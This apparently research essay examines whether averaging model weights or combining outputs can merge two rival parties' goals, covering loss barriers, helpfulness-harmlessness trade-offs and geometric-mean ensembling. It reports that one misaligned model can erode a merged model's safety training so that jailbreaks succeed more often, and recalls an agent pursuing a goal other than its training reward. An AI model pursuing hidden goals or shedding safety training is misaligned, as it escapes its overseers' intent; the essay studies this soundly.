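The formula for a assumes that each reward falls equally fast in every direction. Suppose instead that the networks have two weights, x and y, and that the costs of moving away from the two optima are

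cost to A = 4x² + y²

cost to B = (x − 1)² + 4(y − 1)².

A's best network is (0, 0) and B's is (1, 1), where A cares most about the first weight, x, and B cares most about the second, y. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), gives each party a loss of 1.25. The network (0.2, 0.8) gives each a loss of only 0.8, because each party gets most of what it wants on the weight it cares about more. Negotiators often make this kind of trade, but averaging with a single mixing proportion can't, because it gives x and y the same value. Except for the two original networks, every average is worse for both parties than some network that isn't an average of the two.

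Rame and colleagues worked out how much this can cost. If the parties have equal shares and would each lose the same amount, D, by switching to the other's network, the best average falls short of the best possible compromise by at most

¼ × [(M − 1) ÷ (M + 1)]² × D.

M is the largest ratio between the parties' steepness in any direction. The result assumes that each party's cost can be split into separate costs along the same directions, as in the example. In that example, M is 4 and D is 5, so the limit is 0.45, which equals the difference between 1.25 and 0.8. The limit is under 3% of D when M is 2 and about 17% when M is 10. Averaging is therefore nearly harmless when the two parties care about much the same features of the network, but more harmful when those features differ.

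A separate proportion for each weight would solve the problem. In the example, the merger would take 80% of A's x and 20% of A's y. In *CoMerge*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) do something similar with five specialists fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. They divide the network into 289 blocks and learn a separate multiplier for each specialist in each block, 1,445 in all. One reason they give is that simply merging an instruction-following model with a safety model may remove the safety behaviour. They train the multipliers on questions from each field so that the merged model favours the specialist's answer over a simple merge's answer.

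This recovered nearly all of the specialists' performance across five fields. It works because each question has a specialist whose answer counts as right, such as the mathematics model for a mathematics question. But two rivals would disagree about whose answer to prefer in the cases that a merger has to settle.

Another option is to train each network partly on the other party's reward. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the best compromise is (2, −0.6) but averaging the two specialists gives (2, 0). Training one network on a 60–40 mix of the rewards and the other on a 40–60 mix, then averaging them, gives about (2, −0.58). This works better because the networks are already closer to the compromise before averaging. However, each party has to share its reward with the other before training, which is most of what they would need to do to train a joint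 successor.

### Left, right and into the obstacle

In the examples so far, each reward has a single peak and changes smoothly between the two networks. Merging can fail much worse when the reward drops between them. Suppose two agents drive towards an obstacle, and each has one weight that sets its steering. Agent A has a weight of −1 and passes on the left, while agent B has a weight of +1 and passes on the right. The merged agent has a weight of 0, so it drives straight into the obstacle.

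Suppose each party gets a reward of 10 for passing on its preferred side, 6 for passing on the other side and 0 for a crash. The connectivity hypothesis requires an equally weighted average of the two networks to earn at least 8 for each party, but this averaged network crashes and earns 0. Tossing a coin to decide which agent drives would give each party an expected reward of 8. The crash isn't a compromise between the parties' goals, because both parties want to avoid the obstacle.

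This is less of a problem for language models because they choose among words by probability. In the paperclip example, the equal average makes one object or the other, not something halfway between them. A merged driver might similarly choose left or right with equal probability. But if it chose independently at each of five steps, it would choose the same side every time in only 1 of 16 attempts on average. Plans with many steps could therefore still fail after a merger, even if each step comes from one of the original plans.

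*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, for almost all of the penalties it considers for keeping a model near its base, including the one developers use most, there are rewards and networks for which merging weights misses the Pareto front. This rules out a general guarantee, but the proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

Some experiments suggest that averaging works worst near the middle, where two parties of similar strength would presumably want to settle. *Pareto Merging* (2024) reports that rewarded soups offered a wide range of trade-offs between two models but performed notably poorly in the region between them. In recommendation systems, *RecSoup* (2026) also found that adding task vectors wasn't enough to resolve conflicts between objectives, and got better trade-offs by first removing weight changes that served several objectives at once.

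### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers often want chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, but training for one of these aims can reduce another. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares merging models trained for different aims with training on mixed data for all three. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. They trained three copies for one aim each and two copies for two aims each, then merged all five.

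The table gives the average percentage change across the three aims, compared with the model before fine-tuning. Hummer chooses training data by measuring conflict between datasets, and RESM is the researchers' own merging method.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing data by rule of thumb | +3.85% | +0.18% |
| Mixing data with Hummer | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Plain average of weights | +7.39% | +0.04% |
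| Rewarded soup | +9.60% | −0.16% |
| RESM | +14.97% | +3.36% |

On Llama, a rewarded soup did almost as well as the best data mixture. On Mistral, it was no better overall than the unmodified model. Helpfulness rose by 1.1% and harmlessness by 0.8%, but honesty fell by 2.4%.

The aims conflicted more in Mistral than in Llama. Training Llama for honesty reduced its harmlessness by 3.4%, and training it for harmlessness reduced its honesty by 0.3%. In Mistral, training for either aim reduced the other by about 5%. Averaging did worse on Mistral, as one would expect if it works best for compatible rewards. Two models are too few to be sure, though, and mixing data also achieved little on Mistral.

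The 9.60% gain on Llama was also uneven. Most of it came from a 19.3% rise in harmlessness, which Yang and colleagues measured with two benchmarks, one for safety and one for how the model handles refusals. The refusal score rose from 27.0 to 50.1, while the safety score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 90.9. A party that cared mainly about the safety benchmark would have gained nothing from the merger, even though average harmlessness rose.

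### Merging values that conflict

Xu and colleagues tested merging on goals that conflict more sharply. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA2-7B to be helpful and another to be harmless, again using pairs of answers. They then scored the results with separate reward models for the two values, where higher scores are better.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
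| Trained for helpfulness | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Merge of those two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Trained for helpfulness on filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Trained for harmlessness on filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Merge of the filtered models | 2.20 | 0.57 |

There was a clear trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the ordinary merge was better than the base model on both. It kept 81% of the gap between the two specialists on helpfulness and 69% on harmlessness. These percentages add up to 150, and the connectivity hypothesis only requires them to add up to 100.

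These results fit surprisingly well with the simple theory that rewards fall with the squared distance. Under that theory, a blend with 56% of the helpful model would keep 1 − 0.44² ≈ 81% of the gap on helpfulness and 1 − 0.56² ≈ 69% on harmlessness. The 56% was chosen to fit two results, so the match could easily be luck. Still, it suggests that averaging two conflicting models from the same base can give something like the compromise the theory predicts.

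Merging worked less well with three values. When the researchers added a model trained for honesty, the merger of all three scored 1.28 on helpfulness, −1.38 on harmlessness and 0.68 on honesty. The base model scored −0.52 on harmlessness, so a party that cared only about harmlessness would have preferred it to the merger. If the three models were merged in equal proportions, the connectivity hypothesis would require a harmlessness score of at least −0.76, which is higher than the merger's score. Joint training on the three values beat merging on all of them, scoring 1.78, 0.46 and 2.04. However, reward scores can overstate how well joint training works, and Xu and colleagues note that it did less well when GPT-4 compared the answers.

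The paper's own method, VC-Soup, gets better results by changing the training data. It scores every pair of answers on each value and drops the pairs where the values conflict. With two values and the threshold in the table, it keeps roughly the pairs whose preferred answer is better on both. The two models then learn more similar changes, so their weights stay closer together and are easier to average.

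Most of the improvement comes from the filtering, since the filtered helpfulness model already scored 0.12 on harmlessness before any merging, up from −2.56 without the filter. Filtering is a sensible way to make a chatbot that is both helpful and harmless. For two rivals, though, it would remove the cases they need the merged agent to decide, and leave its behaviour in those cases to chance. Filtering also narrowed the range of trade-offs, and neither the filtered harmlessness model nor the final merge was as harmless as the original harmlessness model.

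### Agents trained by reinforcement

Agents that carry out plans are very different from chatbots that answer single questions. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, merged two agents that used simulated apps to complete tasks. Both were trained from the language model Qwen3-8B, one on easy tasks and the other on medium ones. A third agent was trained on both sets for comparison.

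Reinforcement learning (training on a reward) raised the share of test tasks completed from 6.6% to between 12% and 16%. The merged agents, the specialists and the jointly trained agent all fell in that range, with no statistically significant differences between them. McClendon interprets this cautiously because there were only 168 test tasks. Each agent completed between about 20 and 27, so a real difference of a few tasks could easily go unnoticed. The merged agents scored below the others on a finer measure that gives credit for partly completed tasks.

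The agents' task vectors were nearly at right angles, which may be why the choice of merging method made no detectable difference. But the agents were all rewarded for the fraction of automatic checks they passed on a task, and their training differed only in how difficult the tasks were. The experiment is therefore good evidence that merging can keep what agents learned in two short training runs, but little evidence about merging agents with opposed goals.

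Agents with more varied training can be harder to merge fairly. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) studied three agents built from one Qwen2.5-7B base, one each for coding, using tools and remembering long texts. It argues that existing merging methods are suboptimal for the task vectors that reinforcement learning produces. One difficulty is that training changes a far larger share of the weights in some agents than in others. McClendon cites shares from 3.2% to 54.3% for separately trained agents of these three kinds.

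A method called RAM averages changes to weights that several agents modified, but keeps or slightly enlarges changes that only one agent made, which a plain average would dilute. This is a rather arbitrary way to divide influence between rivals, since a party gains by changing weights that the other happened to leave alone.

### How opposed were the rewards?

Many of the rewards in these experiments barely conflicted. When Rame and colleagues merged four versions of an assistant, the four reward models differed in design and training, but all rated the quality of an answer. Their tests on technical questions and film reviews each used two reward models of this kind. Merging these copies is closer to averaging several estimates of the same thing than to combining conflicting goals.

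In the image-generation test, the two rewards came from models of what people find beautiful. Training a network on one of them, called ava, also improved its scores on the other, called cafe. Blending in 10% or 20% of the network trained on cafe gave higher ava scores than the network trained on ava alone. Two parties in this position would both gain from merging, so they'd have little to bargain over.

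Averaging lost its advantage when the rewards were less compatible. The researchers added a third image reward, for pictures that a filter classified as safe for work. This reward tended to favour lower-quality images, because the filter flagged them less often. With all three rewards, joint training scored higher than averaging. Joint training also beat averaging in captioning when one of the rewards was METEOR, a measure of caption quality. Training on METEOR alone gave worse results on the other measures.

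Rame and colleagues acknowledge that averaging would probably do even worse with fully antagonistic rewards, because these would push the networks further apart and make a barrier between them more likely. They add that such rewards would probably also differ more in which directions they penalise most. They suggest training one network on all the rewards first, then making the specialists from it. Rivals could do this only if they agreed to cooperate before either had its own agent.

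Of the values these experiments merged, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted most, since training for either one made the other worse than in the base model. But this conflict came partly from the training data. Xu and colleagues' filtered models were better than the base model on both values, so one network can have a good deal of both. A conflict over how to use a fixed amount of matter is different, and none of these experiments merged agents whose rewards competed that way.

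Earning both rewards also wouldn't prove that a merged agent had kept both goals, because an agent can earn a reward in training while pursuing something else, as the CoinRun agent did. A closer test would use agents like those in the maze experiments, with one fine-tuned to reach the cheese and the other to reach the corner. Researchers could average them in several proportions and put the cheese in new places, where going to either target takes time that the agent needs to reach the other. If an average weighted 60% toward the cheese agent favored the cheese by a steady amount across those mazes, the merged agent would have something like a joint utility function. If the agent didn't trade one target for the other at a stable rate, or wandered between them, averaging would have mixed the networks without combining their goals.

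## Which traits survive when weights are merged, and can this be predicted?

A merged network can score as well as its parents on a test and still behave differently from them in situations the test leaves out. Suppose two networks have to tell cows from camels, and in every test photograph the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. Let x be 1 if the animal is shaped like a cow and −1 if it is shaped like a camel, and let y be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Network A outputs x, network B outputs y, and a positive output means "cow". If a is A's proportion in the average, the merged network outputs

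a × x + (1 − a) × y.

On the test photographs, x and y are always equal, so both parents and every average of them give exactly the right output, and the loss barrier is zero.

Given a photograph of a cow on sand, A answers "cow" and B answers "camel". The merged network outputs 2a − 1, which is positive whenever a is above one half, so a 60–40 average gives A's answer whenever the parents disagree. Nobody could learn this from the barrier, because shape and background never conflict in the test photographs. Two agents with different goals can likewise act alike on everything their developers test, and differ only when the goals compete.

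### A hundred copies of BERT

Real networks can differ in this way even when they score almost the same on ordinary questions. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the early language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary questions. But on simple questions that tested whether they recognised that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

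Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these differences in the loss landscape. They averaged pairs of the 100 copies in different proportions, measured the loss on ordinary questions, and grouped the copies by the loss barriers between them. The resulting groups, of 88 and 12 copies, were almost equally accurate on ordinary questions, at 84.4% and 83.9%. On trap questions that reuse the same words in a misleading way, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. The smaller group seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, while the larger one seemed to use some grammar. The researchers also tried to match up the copies' neurons, but the best match they found left every neuron where it was, so the barriers probably didn't come from the neurons being in different orders.

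Grouping the copies by barriers had therefore separated ones that generalise differently, without using any trap questions. A follow-up, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), calls grouping by barriers and grouping by trap scores essentially equivalent. That slightly overstates the result, since Juneja and colleagues say only that the groups account for some of the poor performers. The pattern was also weaker on a paraphrase task, where the two groups' trap scores differed by about one point. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained for longer, had barriers of a similar size but no clear groups.

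Two smaller findings matter more for merging. The researchers found a curved path between a member of each group along which the loss on ordinary questions stayed nearly constant, but the loss on trap questions rose to a peak partway. When they averaged two copies that both did badly on the trap questions, the merged network had a lower loss on those questions than either parent, although accuracy didn't consistently improve. So the loss along a path can be nearly constant on one test and peak on another, and a merged network can generalise in a way that neither parent did.

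### What a barrier can and can't tell the parties

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) studied the same question with image classifiers, where the researchers could create the difference themselves. They added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, and the box's position indicated the category. A network trained with the boxes learned to rely on them, while a network trained without them had to recognise the object. A simple curved path of low loss connected the two networks, but a straight line between them crossed a barrier of higher loss, even after the researchers reordered the neurons.

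They conjecture that if two networks have a barrier between them that no symmetry can remove, the networks must rely on different features. They also say explicitly that networks with different mechanisms may still be linearly connected, as happened with the cows and camels, and give simple linear models as an example. A low barrier therefore doesn't guarantee that the parents work alike, although Song and Zheng's survey reports the paper as showing that a low barrier implies similar mechanisms.

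Lubana and colleagues also define a stricter test, in which the loss must stay low along the path for every version of the data: with the boxes, without them, with the boxes in random places, and with the photographs swapped. This is closer to what two parties would need, but someone has to think of the versions first. That was easy for the researchers because they had planted the box.

Another of their experiments concerns traits that both parents inherit. They trained a network on images, 90% of which had a box whose position indicated the correct category, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images with no boxes, using a low learning rate. The fine-tuned network still relied on the box. When the box was in a random place, the network classified only 15.3% of the images correctly, and when the researchers swapped the photograph but left the box alone, it gave the box's category 90.7% of the time.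 A training method designed to push the network across a barrier changed these figures to 68.1% and 13.1%.

Averaging two networks fine-tuned from the same base model gives the base model plus part of each network's changes. Traits that neither party's fine-tuning altered will therefore probably survive the merger, including habits that both parties believe they have trained away. If both goals were learned during fine-tuning, these inherited habits could give the merged agent a third set of tendencies that neither party intended.

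In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) later found regions within which random changes to the weights hardly affect performance, and outside which abilities collapse. They didn't repeat the test with trap questions. The regions grow with the size of the model. Pretraining creates one for basic abilities, and later training creates others for specific abilities such as mathematics, coding and safety. If that's right, a merged model could stay inside the region for mathematics but leave the one for safety. The researchers also found that models are far more fragile in the worst directions than in random ones, so two parties can't predict how their own merger will turn out from their models' tolerance for random changes.

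### Does safety training survive?

Safety training is a useful test case because it is meant to change what a model is willing to do, which is closer to a goal than a skill is. The best-known early result is from Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in a paper subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch". According to Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, that paper found that a single misaligned model can dominate the merged model's safety behaviour. More jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, succeed against the merged model, and it produces more toxic text. Its scores on ordinary tasks barely change, so a party that checked only those scores would miss the loss of safety.

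A milder version of the same mixture combines a safety-trained model with its base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share rose, scores on a test of toxic text got worse until they levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and for Qwen they stayed between 60% and 62%. This makes sense because both of the original models had the hazardous knowledge, but only one had safety training.

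In a more recent experiment, however, safety training survived merging better than the trait it was merged with. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, made two versions of the small language model Gemma-3-1B. One learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests even when they were disguised. The researchers then merged the two in equal proportions with four standard methods, including SLERP, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line, and DARE-TIES, which drops some changes at random before applying TIES-Merging.

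| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES-Merging | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Averaging the two parents' weights equally preserved 92% of one parent's refusal rate but only 16% of the other's grading accuracy. The merged model refused 81% of the time, well above the midpoint of about 44% between the refusing parent and the grader, which hardly ever refused. Its grading accuracy was at most 16%, below the 25% or so that guessing would score if the four grades were equally common, so it had probably stopped giving usable grades. It may still have been able to tell mild harm from serious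 harm, but the test couldn't detect that.

The two task vectors were almost exactly at right angles, so overall they didn't change the weights in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the vectors' sizes. The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grader on about 9,000, and the refusal model's changes were four to five times as large in every layer. When two changes conflict, TIES-Merging keeps the larger one, which was the refusal model's in 73.5% of cases.

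To test the explanation, the researchers retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples. That cut the share of large weight changes from 0.10% to 0.002%, but it didn't restore the grading. The plain average now graded 10.5% of prompts correctly, slightly fewer than before, and refused 58.8% of harmful requests. DARE-TIES graded more prompts correctly (20.0%) but refused fewer harmful requests (29.2%). The researchers read this as causal support for their explanation, but the evidence seems weaker than that. Three of the four methods still lost the grading when the weight changes were closer in size, and the retrained model was already worse at refusing before the merge. Rescaling the two original task vectors to the same size before merging would be a cleaner test, which the researchers leave for later work.

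They also checked which attention heads each model needed. Every merged model still relied on between 49% and 65% of the heads that the grader had needed, yet none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. So if two parties inspected a merged model and found the components for both goals still in place, they couldn't conclude that both goals still worked.

This evidence comes from one pair of small models, merged only in equal proportions. An older paper, *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024), reported that existing merging methods didn't resolve a related conflict between making models refuse harmful requests and keeping them from refusing harmless ones. Behaviours that appear only on rare inputs are even harder to check, because some fade when models merge and others persist.

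### Protecting a trait during a merger

Roy and colleagues propose to protect safety training by making it part of the merging rule. Their method, AlignMerge, starts from a model that already behaves safely and looks for a change to its weights that stays close to the specialist models' changes, avoids directions to which safe behaviour is sensitive, and keeps an alignment score above a set minimum.

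They illustrate sensitivity with a model that has two weights. If safe behaviour depends much more on the first, the cost of a change might be

9 × (change in first weight)² + (change in second weight)².

Moving the first weight by 1 then adds 9 to the penalty, while moving the second by 1 adds only 1. Merging can still bring in what is needed from the specialists, but mostly by changing the second weight.

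The researchers report that across five model families, AlignMerge produced safer models than several existing methods did, and that these models matched or beat the best specialist on tasks such as reasoning. One of their main measures scores how cleanly a model's internal numbers for safe prompts separate from those for unsafe ones. That score may not match what the model does, just as the CoinRun critic's scores didn't match the agent's moves. The researchers also measured toxicity and had another model judge the answers, which is more direct evidence of how the merged models behave.

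Two rivals could adapt AlignMerge by each protecting the directions that matter most to its own goal. Where these directions differ, both could keep most of what they care about, much like the negotiators' trade between two weights described earlier. If both care about the same direction but want opposite changes along it, the penalty only holds the model near its starting point there, so the merged agent would have the base model's tendency on the question they disagree about. AlignMerge also needs a starting model whose behaviour everyone accepts and a score for that behaviour. A developer adding skills to its own assistant has both, but rivals would have to negotiate them.

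### Personality and style

Task vectors can change a model's manner as well as its skills, as the GPT-2 experiment with toxic comments showed. *Personality Vector* (2025) applies merging to the personality of language models. Personality suits tests of blending because a model can have a trait to a greater or lesser degree. But being outgoing doesn't usually stop a model from being conscientious, so blending traits, like blending skills, doesn't test what merging does to conflicting goals.

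A model merged from parents with different styles may also be unable to switch between those styles. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to give short, direct answers and another to write out long reasoning first. They wanted a merged model that would do either on request. Instead, changing the merge proportions made its answers longer or shorter overall, and the output followed the parent with the larger share regardless of which style the prompt asked for.

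This failure would matter a great deal to two parties, because they might agree that the merged agent should serve A's goal in some circumstances and B's in others. The agent would then have to keep both tendencies and choose between them correctly. In these merges the tendencies blended, and the one with the bigger share determined the behavior throughout. The merged models did keep the styles separate when Kim and colleagues instead trained each copy on a mixture of 70% one style and 30% the other, since each copy had already partly learned when to use each style.

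### What makes models mergeable?

The barrier between two models might help predict how well they will merge, since Song and Zheng cite evidence that merging tends to succeed less when the barrier is higher. However, measuring a barrier means building and testing blends of the models, so it is closer to trying the merger than to predicting it. The angle between two task vectors is easy to calculate, but it would have wrongly predicted a good merge for the grader and the refuser, whose vectors were nearly at right angles. Comparing the vectors' sizes would have worked better for that pair, although the retraining experiment suggests that size isn't enough either.

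Kim and colleagues conclude that how well models merge depends on the models themselves, particularly how they were trained, and not only on the merging rule. They trained a mathematics specialist and a code specialist from the language model Qwen3-4B and merged them in a range of proportions. As the code specialist's share rose, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no blend matched both specialists on their own subjects. When the parents were instead trained on 70–30 mixtures of the two subjects, a wide range of proportions worked well.

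The contrast is convincing, but much of the fall in mathematics comes from moving towards the code specialist, which itself scored only about 54% on that test. When the researchers added a third specialist, for following instructions, and searched for the best proportions, a plain weighted merge scored 83.1%, against 84.4% for the mathematics specialist. Single-subject parents can therefore merge quite well if somebody tunes the proportions against a test.

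The paper's method, Mixture-Trained Merging, makes the parents compatible over several rounds. Each round trains the branches, tests many blends of them, and starts the next round from the blend with the best average score. The same tests also determine how much of each branch's next training covers the other subjects. The final models had the highest average score of the methods compared, with the clearest gains in following instructions. On the mathematics test, the method scored 82.4%, slightly below the plain merge of three specialists.

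A recipe found this way seems to carry over to other models to some extent. The researchers applied the training mixtures and merging proportions they had found for Qwen3-4B, unchanged, to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model. The average score was 37.5%, compared with 34.1% for an equal merge of specialists, but the mathematics score was lower, at 32.0% compared with 37.0%. So a recipe that carries over on average can still fail for one skill, which is a problem if the skills belong to different owners.

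The advice to train the parents on each other's objectives has the same drawback for rivals as Bone Soups, because the rivals would have to cooperate before the merger. The method also picks its starting points by their average score over all the objectives, which assumes the parties agree on how much each objective should count.

*A Broader Look at Model Merging* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why the parents alone don't determine how good a merger can be. The researchers used held-back examples to train the merged model further, rather than only to choose the proportions. This let its weights change in ways that no combination of the task vectors could produce. The extra training raised average accuracy on nine image tasks by 9 to 20 points, depending on the merging method. The gain almost disappeared when the researchers kept only the part of the change that some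 combination of task vectors could have produced. Further training helped even with only one example per category.

So a good merged network may exist close to the blends without being one of them. But whoever supplied the examples would steer the result in directions that came from neither parent. Yang and colleagues also stress that merged models are very sensitive to the exact proportions, so a prediction that two models are "mergeable" is of little use unless it specifies which proportions work.

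### Predicting preferences instead of scores

These predictions all concern performance on tests with an answer key. Conflicts between two goals have no answer key, so the parties would need to predict the merged model's preferences. The merged model could keep 95% of both parents' test scores and still favor A's goal in every conflict.

Researchers could test whether a merged model's preferences are predictable by adapting the method that Mazeika and colleagues used to fit utility functions to language models' choices. They would fine-tune two copies of one base model towards different goals that compete for the same resources. They would then ask each copy to choose between many pairs of outcomes, fit a utility function to its answers, and record a prediction of what the merged model will prefer. After that, they would average the copies' weights, question the merged model in the same way,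 and compare its choices with the prediction.

The obvious forecast is Dai's joint utility function, and a small example shows how it could fail. Suppose the researchers have put the parents' utilities on a common scale. On one pair of outcomes, A prefers the first by 2 units and B prefers the second by 1. If A's share is s, the merged model should prefer the first by

2 × s − 1 × (1 − s) = 3s − 1.

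If the merged model's answers show a preference of 0.5, then s, A's share, is 0.5. On another pair, A prefers the first outcome by 1 unit and B prefers the second by 3, so a share of 0.5 predicts a preference of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Under the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, with all spreads equal to 1, the merged model should then choose the first outcome about 24% of the time. If it chooses that outcome 76% of the time instead, the second pair implies a share of 1, not 0.5. One such conflict could be noise, but if many pairs gave different shares, the merged model wouldn't be pursuing any fixed mix of the two goals.

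The researchers would repeat this for several mixing proportions, to see whether A's share of the weights predicts its share of the preferences. The formula for steepness in the previous section gives one forecast. Other forecasts are that the merged model resembles the parent with the larger task vector, that it reverts to the base model's preferences, or that it chooses as an ensemble of the two parents would. The comparison should concentrate on pairs where the parents disagree, because large models share many preferences and almost any forecast would look accurate on the remaining pairs.

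The experiment would also need several copies of each parent. The 100 BERTs had nearly identical training but still differed by up to 66 points on a kind of question their training didn't cover. If two copies trained for A's goal behave differently in new situations, nobody can predict precisely what goals a model merged from one of them will have. Stated preferences may not drive behaviour, so the researchers should also give the models tasks in which they spend a limited budget, including tasks quite unlike their training.

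Two parties could learn some of a merged network's traits by testing it, without a forecast. Averaging weights takes little compute, so they could build the network, test it for as long as they liked, and delete it if either objected, all before handing over any assets. That is an advantage over a successor that takes months to train. But they could only test it in situations they could stage, and the CoinRun agent would have passed every test that kept the coin by the wall. A forecasting rule that had held for many earlier pairs of models, in situations far from their training, would give them some reason to trust the merged network in the situations they couldn't stage.

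## Can both networks be kept and run as one agent?

The parties could keep both networks unchanged, run them side by side and combine their outputs, rather than average their weights, which might not preserve both goals. Suppose the agent has to choose between A's favourite action, B's favourite and one that both parties find acceptable. The first two rows of the table give the probability that each network assigns to each action, and the last two combine those probabilities.

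| | A's favourite | B's favourite | Shared option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Network B | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Average | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% |
| Geometric mean | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The geometric mean multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root, which gives √(0.60 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17 for each favourite and 0.35 for the shared option. Dividing each value by the total, about 0.70, makes them add up to 100%.

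Averaging the two networks' probabilities has the same effect as tossing a coin to decide which network acts. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) uses this to save computation by running only one randomly chosen model for each word-piece. But choosing at random doesn't help two rival networks find actions acceptable to both. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities favours actions to which neither network gives a very low probability, and under some conditions it does exactly what Dai's joint utility function requires.

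### Why the geometric mean matters

The derivation depends on the usual fine-tuning penalty for moving away from the starting model, here called the reference. If y is a complete response and R_A is A's reward, training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

average of R_A(y) − β × average of log[p(y) ÷ p_ref(y)],

where both averages are over the responses the model gives, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

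p_A(y) = p_ref(y) × exp[R_A(y) ÷ β] ÷ Z_A.

Z_A is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. B's network has the same form, with R_B and Z_B. If s is A's share, the weighted geometric mean is

p_A(y)^s × p_B(y)^(1 − s) = p_ref(y) × exp{[s × R_A(y) + (1 − s) × R_B(y)] ÷ β} ÷ constant.

The two powers of p_ref multiply to give p_ref itself, and the constant disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The result is the same solution that training on s × R_A + (1 − s) × R_B would have found. So two parties can get the ideal network for their joint reward without training it or finding the goal inside either network.

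If the reference in the example gives all three actions equal probability and β is 1, A's probabilities correspond to rewards of about 2.48 for its own favourite, 0 for B's favourite and 1.95 for the shared option. B's rewards are the same with the two favourites swapped. With equal shares, each favourite has a joint reward of 1.24 and the shared option has 1.95. The agent still chooses the shared option only half the time because the penalty keeps it close to the reference. Raising all the combined probabilities to the fourth power and then rescaling them increases that to 89%, and has the same effect as cutting β to a quarter.

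The combined agent's choices still depend on the scale of each owner's rewards. If B's owner multiplies every reward by 4 before training and A's owner doesn't, the agent chooses B's favourite 52% of the time and A's only 1%. Training B with a quarter of the penalty has the same effect. If both owners exaggerate by the same factor, the agent chooses the shared option 89% of the time, as before. Some training methods ignore the scale of the rewards, which would prevent this manipulation, but then the geometric mean no longer exactly matches the weighted sum of the original rewards.

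### One word at a time

The derivation covers complete responses, but language models write one word-piece at a time. Computing the geometric mean over complete responses would require scoring every possible response, so in practice developers apply the formula at each step, which can give a different result.

Suppose an agent first chooses between a left and a right road, and both networks give each road a probability of 50%. The right road has no forks, but the left road soon splits in two, and A's network takes one branch 99% of the time while B's takes the other 99% of the time. If the agent takes the geometric mean of the two networks' probabilities for each complete route, it gets about 0.05 for each left-hand route and 0.5 for the right-hand one. After rescaling these to sum to 1, it goes right 83% of the time. If it combines the probabilities one step at a time, it goes right 50%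 of the time, because both networks give the same probabilities at the first choice.

In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) steer a single reference model with the weighted scores of separate value models, one for each objective. They report better trade-offs than from combining separately fine-tuned models. But this wouldn't fully solve the problem of the roads. A value model that is ideal for A's goal scores each option as if A will make all the later choices, and B's does the same for B, so both score the left road too highly. To predict the dispute, a value model would have to be trained on the joint reward, with the shares already settled.

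### Combining outputs across lineages

Networks from different lineages have different reference models, so the powers of p_ref no longer combine into one. The geometric mean is then the best solution for the joint reward relative to a blend of the two references,

p_refA(y)^s × p_refB(y)^(1 − s).

The agent still pursues the weighted sum of the rewards, so this is less damaging than it may sound. But the agent also inherits a mixture of both base models' habits, which nobody negotiated. The parties could remove this mixture by dividing each network's probabilities by those of its own base model, then applying both ratios to one agreed base model. Proxy-tuning already does this with one network, using the difference between a small model before and after fine-tuning to steer a larger one. Doing it for two parties would usually require running four networks.

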